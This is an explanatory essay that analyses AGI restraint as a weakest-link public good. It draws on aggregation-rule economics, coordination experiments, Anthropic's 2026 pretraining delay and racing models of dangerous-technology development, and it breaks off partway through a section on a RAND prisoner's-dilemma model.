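# AGI restraint as a weakest-link public good, and how long it could last

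## What does it mean to call AGI restraint a weakest-link public good?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all of it. Some researchers fear that a developer who built such a system without a reliable way to control it could cause a global catastrophe. They argue for restraint, which means delaying or not building AI systems that are still too dangerous. Most proposed bans target superintelligence. For instance, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training until development can go ahead safely. Restraint can also be milder, such as a company delaying one training run by a few weeks. A defector is any state, company or group that builds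 a prohibited system while others hold back, whether or not it signed an agreement.

The safety that restraint is meant to bring is what economists call a public good, because nobody can shut anyone else out of it and one person's enjoyment does not reduce another's. If the world avoids an AI catastrophe, a country that did nothing to help is as safe as one that gave up a great deal of money. Clean air and the eradication of smallpox have the same two properties. Such goods tend to be undersupplied, because each contributor bears the full burden of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit. The size of the shortfall depends on how the contributions combine.

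### Aggregation rules

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. The rule that turns individual contributions into a total now goes by the name of aggregation technology; Hirshleifer's own term was the social composition function. Write x₁ to xₙ for the contributions of n actors and X for the amount of the good that everyone gets. Three rules are basic:

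- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work roughly like this.
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The total equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer's illustration was a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch.
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The total equals the largest contribution. If one country deflects an asteroid, the smaller efforts of the others add nothing.

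Later economists added intermediate rules. Under a weaker-link rule, the lowest contribution counts most, but the others still count. One way to write this is as a generalised mean, X = [(x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ)/n]^(1/r), with r below 1. The lower r is, the more weight small contributions get, and as r goes to minus infinity, X approaches the minimum. Under a threshold rule, there is no benefit until contributions reach some level T, when the whole benefit appears.

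Suppose five developers show restraint at levels of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 2, with higher numbers meaning more caution. No real scale of this kind exists, so the numbers only illustrate how the rules differ. The table gives the total under each rule and how it changes when either the most cautious or the least cautious developer adds one unit. The weaker-link row uses r = −1, the harmonic mean, and the threshold row requires a sum of 39.

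| Rule | Total | Most cautious goes from 10 to 11 | Least cautious goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-shot | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Weaker-link | 5.28 | 5.33 | 6.41 |
| Threshold | no benefit | full benefit | full benefit |

Under summation, it makes no difference who adds the unit. Under the weakest-link rule, only the developer at 2 can increase safety, and only until it reaches 8, where the next-lowest developer becomes the limit. The other four together hold 28 units of restraint above 2, which add no safety. Under the weaker-link rule, a unit from the least cautious developer adds about 22 times as much safety as a unit from the most cautious one, so the careful developers' effort is nearly wasted.

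A threshold can also apply to the number of participants. If safety required only four of the five developers to reach a level of 8, the group in the example would meet the threshold, and the developer at 2 would do no harm. This would be true if, to build a dangerous system, a defector needed supplies that the other four control.

### Why restraint seems to fit the minimum

Calling AGI restraint a weakest-link public good means that the level of danger depends on the most reckless developer. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, it does not matter how many other developers refrained from building one. Suppose five developers have restraint scores of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 2. Subtracting each score from a fixed ceiling, say 12, gives recklessness scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10. The world's safety is the lowest restraint score, 2, and its danger is the highest recklessness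 score, 10.

Much of the political argument about pausing depends on this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that not building the technology might simply place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His worry is partly about who would hold the power, which is a separate matter from whether anyone would lose control of the system. In both cases, though, a careful developer achieves little by abstaining if a less careful one continues.

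The minimum is an idealisation even if one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because carelessness makes a catastrophe more likely, not certain. Suppose four careful developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing one, and a reckless developer runs a 30% risk. The chance that all goes well is 0.99⁴ × 0.70, or about 67%. If one careful developer stops, that chance rises by less than one percentage point. If the reckless developer halves its risk, the chance rises to about 82%. The reckless developer has the largest effect on the result but doesn't determine it alone, so the case fits a weaker-link rule. The approximation also gets worse as the number of fairly careful developers grows, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

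### Barrett's types

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these distinctions to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). According to a review by Anomaly (2009), the book arranges global public goods on a spectrum by how much cooperation they need. One end has goods that a single best effort can supply, such as asteroid defence. The middle has aggregate efforts, such as slowing climate change, which need some or most countries, so Monaco and Montenegro can stay out of a climate treaty without noticeable effect. The other end has weakest-link goods, which need every country.

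Smallpox eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link public good. According to a commentary in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease would still exist. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the commentary expresses doubt that eradication could succeed today.

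Barrett gave a chapter to another type of public good, mutual restraint, which states supply by agreeing on what they should not do, such as use or test nuclear weapons. AGI restraint belongs to this type, which changes what "weakest" means. In disease eradication, a poor or collapsed state may be unable to do its part, and richer states can help by sending money and vaccines. But a state without the means to build AGI complies with restraint automatically. The weakest link will be an actor that has chips and engineers and wants to go ahead, possibly one of the most powerful in the world, and foreign aid will not make it more restrained.

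Under mutual restraint, each party contributes by not doing something, but this does not determine how the contributions combine. If one state breaks a moratorium by testing a nuclear weapon, most of the benefit of the other states' restraint remains. Whether the same would be true of AGI restraint depends on what a system built by one defector could do.

Anomaly also raised an objection that applies to AI. Barrett had suggested that a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning might count as a global public good, since most people oppose cloning, and had extended the argument to therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly replied that the framework is attractive because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views, and that bans on therapeutic cloning and enhancement do not meet this standard. Avoiding a catastrophe does meet it, but people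 disagree about whether restraint is the way to avoid one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. A government that shares this view doubts that the benefit justifies restraint, or that restraint is the way to get it, so it is not free-riding on a benefit it wants.

For AI safety as a whole, no one rule will do. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, assign three of the types to different parts of the field:

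- Common standards for safety assessment are an aggregate effort. They need broad participation, or developers will move to places with lighter rules.
- Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction could create risks for all.
- Research breakthroughs, for example in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), are a best-shot good. One team's success can serve everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate resources.

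This list does not include mutual restraint, and its weakest-link entry concerns the capacity to monitor, which richer states can help poorer ones build. A different part of the paper, on competition between states, covers the question of a capable state that decides to go ahead. Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that the great powers may be a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. Such a group could supply research, but under a strict minimum rule it could not supply restraint unless it could also make everyone else hold back.

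### What the label assumes

Calling AGI restraint a "weakest-link public good" assumes four things. Any one of them could be false while the others hold, and each failure would replace the minimum with a different structure, so each needs its own test.

Calling AGI restraint a weakest-link public good assumes that a single unsafe system could cause global and irreversible harm. If the harm were local or recoverable, it would accumulate over many systems, and restraint would be more like cutting emissions, where each contribution helps a little.

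The level of AGI restraint is set by the least restrained actor among those with the computing power, knowledge and people to build a prohibited system. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. It matters a great deal whether that number is five or five hundred, and the number can change as chips spread and methods improve.

Calling restraint a weakest-link good assumes that nobody can stop a defector's project. If other states could detect the project and shut it down in time, a strong coalition could supply the good without the defector's consent, and restraint would resemble a threshold good. Good defences would have a similar effect. Amodei's essay relies on this possibility, describing well-built AI as likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly. To the extent that this is right, safety is partly a best-shot good, and the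 most capable careful developer contributes by going ahead.

The need for restraint lasts for decades, and a weakest link that has to hold for forty years is a much bigger problem than one that has to hold for eighteen months. Amodei argued in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

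### One company's delay in late 2026

An event from November 2026 shows how hard it is to infer these rules from real behaviour. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted Amodei's account, which said the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

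Lifland reports that when the AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model, the arrival of dangerous capabilities moved back by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The weakest-link rule predicts how much time the world gains when one company holds back and the others do not. The date on which dangerous capabilities first exist anywhere is the earliest of the developers' separate dates. If the leader is g days ahead of the runner-up and delays itself by D days, the first date is postponed by D or g days, whichever is smaller. With a lead of ten days, a delay of 42 days would postpone it by only ten. If the company that delays is not in the lead, the date does not move.

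But competitors only partly explain the figure of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic delayed one phase of training and continued its research, as Lifland notes when comparing the delay with other measures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* why limits on pretraining alone may do little. They examined a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree to limit how well their models predict text in pretraining. Companies could still improve their models through post-training, the further training that follows. Larsen et al. find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training to produce AI that matches top human researchers. Companies would also keep discovering better methods. These would accumulate unused, allowing quick catch-up growth once the limit ended,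 and someone could steal them.

Estimates for other measures, all from the AI Futures Project or based on its models, support the same conclusion. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on its successors. If that practice continued throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate of about a year's delay from a much stricter measure, a 15%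 cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities. These measures are not directly comparable with the pretraining delay, since a wait recurs with every model and that delay happened once. But the estimates suggest that the small figure for the pretraining delay is largely due to how little of Anthropic's work it affected, so that figure is poor evidence of what would happen if one leading company stopped entirely while the rest continued.

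Even the size of the contribution is in doubt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that such a public statement would be a risky cover because an employee would probably expose it.

One developer's restraint can also change what the others do, but the weakest-link formula treats their contributions as independent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If so, restraint by the leader has some value even while a less careful rival carries on, and the weaker-link rule fits better than the minimum. The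 size of the effect depends on how much the followers borrow from the leader, and it shrinks as they learn to progress on their own.

Restraint can also spread by example or by bargaining. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which competitors copy a careful company's practices to attract staff and customers. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Geoffrey Irving, 2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if others do not pause in response. Under a strict minimum rule, a pause by any company except the least cautious makes the world no safer unless others respond, and Irving's condition limits what the pausing company loses if they do not. But as Irving acknowledges, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

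## What does the theory predict when the lowest contribution decides?

On Hirshleifer's low-lying island of Anarchia, each owner decides privately how high to build their stretch of the sea wall. An owner who builds higher than the lowest neighbour wastes money, because the water will come in at the neighbour's stretch. An owner who builds lower than everyone else saves money but lets in water that floods the whole island, starting with their own land. Nobody can free-ride by building nothing and relying on the walls others pay for, since one missing stretch leaves the whole island unprotected.

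Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under the best-shot rule. He also thought this could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on every member doing their duty. If the argument applies to AGI, there is more reason to expect voluntary restraint than the term "weakest-link" suggests.

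### Why any common height can last

If five identical owners build a wall whose lowest point is X metres high, each gets protection worth 10X − X²/2 and pays 4 for each metre they build. Raising the lowest point slightly is worth 10 − X per metre to each owner, so an owner who could count on the others to match would stop at 6 metres, where that value equals the cost of 4.

Now suppose the lowest of the other walls is 3 metres high. An owner who also builds 3 metres gets protection worth 25.5 and pays 12, for a net gain of 13.5. Building 4 metres gives the same protection but costs 16, which leaves 9.5. Building 2 metres gives protection worth 18 and costs 8, which leaves 10. The owner does best by matching the lowest of the other walls, and this holds for any height up to 6 metres. If the other walls are all higher than that, the owner does best by building only 6 metres, even though the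 others' extra height is then wasted. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied this reasoning to the teams that keep computer systems running. In his two-player game, a player's best reply is min(x, x̄), where x is the other player's effort and x̄ is the effort the player would choose if their own effort alone decided the result.

An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. Every common height from 0 to 6 metres is therefore an equilibrium. The island can stay without a wall, even though every owner would like one, because nobody gains by building alone.

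The owners agree that 6 metres is the best equilibrium, since each gains 18 there, compared with 13.5 at 3 metres and nothing at 0. Six metres is also best for the island as a whole. At height X, an extra metre all the way round costs 20 and is worth 5 × (10 − X), and the two are equal when X is 6. Varian shows that the best equilibrium and the social ideal coincide for any number of identical players. They differ under summation, where efforts add up. If the same five owners were piling earth onto one shared bank, they would stop at 6 metres, although 9.2 metres would serve them best.

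Hirshleifer expected the owners to reach the top of the range. One reason is that they might build in turn, each able to see the others' walls. The last owner will match the lowest wall so far, up to 6 metres. The earlier owners can foresee this, so the first can safely build to 6 metres. Varian shows that when players move in sequence, the highest matching level is the only equilibrium left.

This optimism depends on the minimum rule holding exactly. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, studied weaker-link rules, where higher contributions still count a little. They found a single equilibrium, which does not usually approach the best equilibrium of the minimum rule as the rule gets closer to a pure minimum. Suppose the island has two owners and X is a generalised mean very close to the minimum. When their walls are equal, adding a millimetre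 to one wall raises X by half a millimetre, and removing one lowers it by the same amount. Each owner therefore compares the cost of 4 with half of 10 − X, and both stop at 2 metres instead of 6. With five owners, adding a millimetre to one wall raises X by only a fifth of a millimetre, and nobody finds it worth building. If AGI restraint follows a weaker-link rule, as seems likely when every developer carries some risk, much of the ordinary temptation to free-ride returns.

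Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that Anarchia does not fit the minimum rule, because an owner who wants more protection can build a wall around their own property, including the inland border. On a square island split between two owners, each would need a wall as long as three sides of the island instead of two, which costs half as much again, but the neighbour's choice would no longer matter. The minimum rule applies only where nobody can protect themselves separately. For AGI, the equivalent of the inland wall would be a defence that kept one country safe whatever the others built.

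### When one owner wants less

Cornes and Hartley prove that when players differ, the possible equilibria run from zero up to the lowest of the players' ideal levels. Suppose one of the five owners has rocky land, where each metre costs 8 instead of 4. That owner's ideal height is 2 metres, so nobody builds more than 2, and the other four each come out 10 ahead instead of 18.

For the island as a whole, the best height is now 5.2 metres. If the height rose from 2 metres to 5.2, the four willing owners would gain about 31 between them and the reluctant one would lose about 5. The reluctant owner would refuse unless the others paid. In a 1985 correction to his paper, Hirshleifer noted that above the lower of two players' ideal levels, one can gain only if the other loses. Up to 2 metres, the owners have a coordination problem, in which everyone wants the same thing and has to trust the others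 to do it, but trust does not help above that height because their interests conflict.

Larger groups make this worse, because they are more likely to include someone very reluctant. Varian points out that when costs differ, the best outcome for the group depends on the average cost, but the best equilibrium depends on the highest. Suppose each owner's cost per metre is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10. The best height for the group is then 4 metres on average, however many owners there are. The best equilibrium height averages 2.7 metres with two owners, 1.3 with five and 0.4 with twenty.

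A state may want little restraint because it would give up a lot by holding back, or because it thinks the danger is small. A government confident that it can build AGI safely may see almost no reason to hold back. Under the minimum rule, its choice sets the limit for everyone, whether or not its confidence is justified.

### When nobody knows the others' costs

So far, the owners have known one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011) drop this assumption in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. Their motivating example is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever country guards them less well. Each country knows its own costs but has only a probability estimate of the other's.

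A player's last unit of effort is wasted if any other player does less, so each player has to consider how likely that unit is to matter. In the best equilibrium, under suitable conditions on how costs are distributed, a player whose cost is c behaves as if its cost were c/H(c), where H(c) is the chance that all the other players have costs below c. If that chance is one half, the player acts as though its cost had doubled.

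In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, players contribute less because they don't know each other's costs. The good is worth G − G²/2 to each player, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a player's cost is below c is √c. A player with a cost of 0.25 would like a level of 0.75. With one other player, there is a 50% chance that the other's cost is higher, so the player contributes only 0.5. The level of the good averages one third, compared with one half if both players knew each other's costs and coordinated well. With a third player, the level is zero even in the best equilibrium, although three fully informed players could average 0.4.

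Players can repair this damage by announcing their exact costs before they choose. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and they do as well as they would with full information. The group settles on the level that the highest-cost player wants. That player has no reason to lie, and a lower-cost player who exaggerated its costs could only pull the level further below its own ideal. But if players can communicate only whether their situation is favourable, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The published version, *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019), adds that lowering even one player's likely costs benefits everyone.

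Governments know little about how much their rivals would give up for AI safety, so a detailed exchange of views could be useful even before they sign anything. But the result on honesty assumes that no state wants the others to show more restraint than it shows itself. A state that hoped to get ahead would have an incentive to exaggerate its own commitment.

### What happened in laboratory groups

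Economists have tested these predictions by paying people, mostly students, to play the games. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) compared all three basic rules. The theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, and the results strongly confirmed it when players chose in sequence. When players chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress toward the ideal.

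The weakest-link version of that experiment had only two players. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a much less encouraging result from larger groups. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking. A student's pay in each round was $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus $0.10 times the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest number.

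In all seven groups, the lowest number chosen was 1 from the fourth round on, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing it. Misunderstanding does not explain this, because when the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, 84% of the students immediately chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Pairs with the same payoffs did far better. When two students stayed together, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several studies of this kind, which show how sharply success falls with group size:

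| Players in the group | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Some of these rows are based on very few groups, but the trend is clear, and the payoffs explain much of it. Raising one's choice by one step costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if everyone else has gone at least that high, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. To justify choosing 7 in a pair, a player needs to think the partner is more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, if the other 15 choose independently, the player needs to be more than 95% sure of each of them, so even a player who is quite trusting can sensibly choose a lower number.

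The collapse depends on the payoff rule as well as group size. In related experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the group's median choice, and groups of nine did not slide to the bottom. Nearly all of them converged on their first-round median. One cautious player can't move the median, but under the minimum rule a single player who drops to 1 makes a high choice unprofitable for everyone else. If the other states could contain a defector, AGI restraint would be closer to the median game, and the initial level of restraint would matter a great deal.

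Theory therefore predicts that weakest-link goods will do better than summation goods, but large groups in the laboratory fail to provide them almost every time. The collapse to 1 is consistent with the equilibrium analysis, since everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, but it contradicts the extra assumption that people will find the best equilibrium because they all prefer it. Cornes and Hartley, whose own theory allows an equilibrium at every matching level, say the experimental evidence does not support that assumption.

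### A threshold nobody knows

In those experiments, each increase in the lowest contribution improved the result by a known amount. With AI, there may instead be a threshold of restraint that prevents catastrophe if everyone meets it, but nobody knows where that threshold is. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested how such uncertainty affects groups under the weakest-link and summation rules in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*.

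The experiment had 580 participants in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each person had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them, at €0.10 each for the first ten and €0.50 each for the rest. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed the threshold, each member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to reach the threshold individually. Under summation, the group's total had to reach ten times the threshold. In some groups the threshold was known to be 15 tokens per person. In others it was equally likely to be any whole number from 14 to 16, or from 10 to 20, with matching ranges for the group total under summation.

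Participants played once without communicating. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups without telling anyone the results, and the participants played again after each had made a non-binding pledge and proposed a total for the group. These were the average chances of reaching the threshold in the second round:

| Rule | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
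| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, the weakest-link rule produced the better result, as Hirshleifer would have expected. When it was uncertain, summation did better. Average contributions hardly changed, but under the weakest-link rule with the wide range of possible thresholds, 5% of people contributed nothing, and 40% of groups were certain to fail because at least one member had given less than the lowest possible threshold. Under summation, other members could make up for those who gave too little.

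The weakest-link finding is clear, although it comes from only ten groups per treatment, or eight where the range was narrow. The summation results are less settled. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, an uncertain threshold cut success under summation from 80% to 7%, and Carlsson and colleagues cannot fully explain why their own results differ. Their participants mostly kept their pledges, unlike those in the earlier experiments, and had no practice rounds in which to see how others behaved.

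No one knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers can lose control of it, so AGI restraint looks more like the experiment's wide range than its known threshold. An agreement could still give states a clear number to coordinate on, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. But meeting the known threshold in the experiment prevented the loss, while a limit on AI might be set too high to do so. Varian similarly argues that, under the weakest-link rule, a legal standard of care with liability for those who fall below it can steer people to the best of the many equilibria.

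### What restores coordination

In the Vienna experiment, pledges raised weakest-link success from 30% to 90% when the threshold was known, but only from 2% to 15% with the wide range of possible thresholds. According to Weber, large groups in other experiments have often failed even when they could communicate. Who communicates may matter. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) mentions a study in which one player read out a prepared statement urging the others to coordinate, which helped groups of two but not groups of ten. In Vienna, all ten members made pledges, and people were more likely to keep their own when others had pledged similar amounts.

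Cartwright and colleagues also tested whether one person could lead by example. In groups of four, one player chose publicly before the rest. Some groups did well because the leader chose a high number and the others followed, but most remained inefficient. The researchers attribute this more to the leaders than to the followers. Leaders who volunteered did no better than those picked at random. This is the closest laboratory parallel to one AI company pausing in the hope that others will copy it. It suggests that such a pause sometimes works, but is unlikely to if it is half-hearted.

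Cartwright and colleagues list two other remedies that have reduced coordination failure: letting people choose whether to enter the game, and temporarily raising the reward for coordinating. A person who opts in shows some confidence that the group will succeed. Rivalry with another group can also help. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) had groups of three compete for a prize and found almost no free-riding when each group's weakest performer determined its result. But groups of three have a fair chance of coordinating even without a rival, and if everyone in the world has to hold back, there is no outside group to compete against.

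Weber's own remedy was to start with a small group and grow it slowly. In five control sessions, 12 students played together from the beginning, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played first and the rest joined gradually, mostly one at a time, after seeing the results of every earlier round. When these groups first reached 12 members, three had a lowest choice of 7, three had one between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. In three further sessions, groups also grew gradually but newcomers did not know the group's history, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all three before the group reached full size. Weber also let four participants decide how fast to add members. All four went too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

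An agreement on AGI could grow in the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one led by the United States and China, and pairs coordinate more reliably than larger groups. Other states could join after seeing several years of verified compliance. But Weber's students could not affect the result while they waited to join, whereas a state outside the agreement could still build AGI. The method would suit AGI only if few other states could build it, or if the founders could restrain those states in the meantime.

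### How much carries over to AGI

The number of capable actors matters as much for AGI as it does in the laboratory. If two or three governments control everyone who could build a prohibited system, the relevant laboratory results are those for pairs and trios. If fifteen independent developers could build one, spontaneous agreement looks hopeless, and they would need pledges, inspections or a way to contain defectors.

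States face different stakes, which favour restraint. The students had to be more than 50% confident in the rest of the group because each step cost half of what it could earn. A state that valued avoiding a catastrophe at 50 times what it gave up by holding back would need only a 2% chance that everyone else was holding back too. With 15 others acting independently, it would have to think each one about 77% likely to hold back, compared with more than 95% under the students' threshold. This calculation includes only what a state gives up directly. It would need more confidence if holding back alone would also put it behind a hostile rival.

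Players in these games gain nothing from getting ahead of the others. A student who chose 1 while everyone else chose 7 earned $0.60 more than the others in that round, but $0.60 less than if they had also chosen 7. Students defected because they feared someone else would, so reassurance could prevent it. But a state might hope that building AGI first would give it power over its rivals, which could tempt it to defect even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back. Pledges and a good track record do not remove that temptation, and they could strengthen it because the defector would expect no competition.

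Laboratory players can also survive a bad round. Students who stayed in the same pair varied widely in their first choices, but about 90% were choosing 7 by the seventh round. They learned to trust each other through failures that cost them at most about a dollar each. After an uncontrolled AGI, states might not get another chance. They could learn this way only from smaller breaches, such as a company exceeding an agreed training limit without causing harm, and only if other states found out.

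## Why would a state break restraint that also protects it?

A state that builds AGI while others hold back might gain a large advantage over them in military power, trade and influence, unlike an owner who builds a low wall on Hirshleifer's island. A state's restraint therefore makes a catastrophe less likely, which helps everyone, but also makes a rival's victory more likely, which hurts that state.

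*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this trade-off, and most later models build on it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and cutting corners on safety decides the race, so in equilibrium every team takes no precautions. The danger falls as capability matters more, and as the teams' enmity (how much they mind another team winning) decreases.

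### A contest on top of a weakest link

In that model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead lets the most reckless player set the danger for everyone, as under the weakest-link rule. Each of N players chooses a level of recklessness x, which makes its technology stronger but may trigger a catastrophe. F(x) is the chance that level x does so. Player i's expected payoff is

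Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × πᵢ × xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α) − F(x_max),

where x_max is the highest level anyone chooses. A catastrophe costs every player 1. If there is none, the winner gets a prize worth πᵢ and the others get nothing. A player with π = 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk in return for ten more points on its chance of winning. The exponent α measures how sharp the contest is. When it is near zero, everyone has about the same chance of winning, and when it is very high, the most reckless player almost always wins.

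Polborn's historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity, a position that corresponds to π = 0. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million.

In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless. The most reckless player determines the danger, so a more careful player can loosen its restrictions without increasing the danger. Loosening them improves its chance of winning, so it keeps loosening them until it is just as reckless. This holds even for a player who cares very little about the prize.

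Suppose two players with π = 0.1 and α = 3 each choose a level of recklessness that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If one becomes 10% more reckless, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%, a gain of about 0.007. The risk of catastrophe rises by 0.1 percentage points, a loss of about 0.001. The first player goes ahead, and the other follows. When the risk reaches 6.7%, the loss from another 10% increase would slightly exceed the gain, so neither goes further.

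If the risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the safest possible equilibrium has a chance of catastrophe of

F = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

Here π belongs to the player who values winning most. The other players' preferences don't affect the result, because they would match any level that player chose, and a level is stable only if that player doesn't want to exceed it. With two players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives 1/(1 + 4 × 3.5), or 6.7%. With α = 30, it gives 42%, and each player's expected payoff is about −0.39, compared with 0.05 under complete safety.

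One player who is keener than the rest can raise the risk a lot. If five players all have π = 0.01 and α is 30, the risk is about 5%. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, the risk is 32%.

These figures are for the best case, since every higher level of recklessness up to the maximum is also an equilibrium. If α is high enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the players value the prize. Hirshleifer's hopeful result about weakest-link goods is therefore much weaker when players also compete. On the island, the best equilibrium was the best outcome for identical owners, but in Polborn's game even the best equilibrium carries a risk that all the players would like to remove.

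### When each side would keep to a mutual pause

Polborn's players can always become slightly more reckless. Governments may face a cruder choice between joining a pause and racing. People often call that choice a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each side wants to do what the other does, so it holds back if the other holds back and defects if the other defects. The laboratory games in which payoffs depended on the lowest number chosen were stag hunts with many players.

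*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that either game is possible. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. A country that develops at the normal pace against an accelerating rival builds AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

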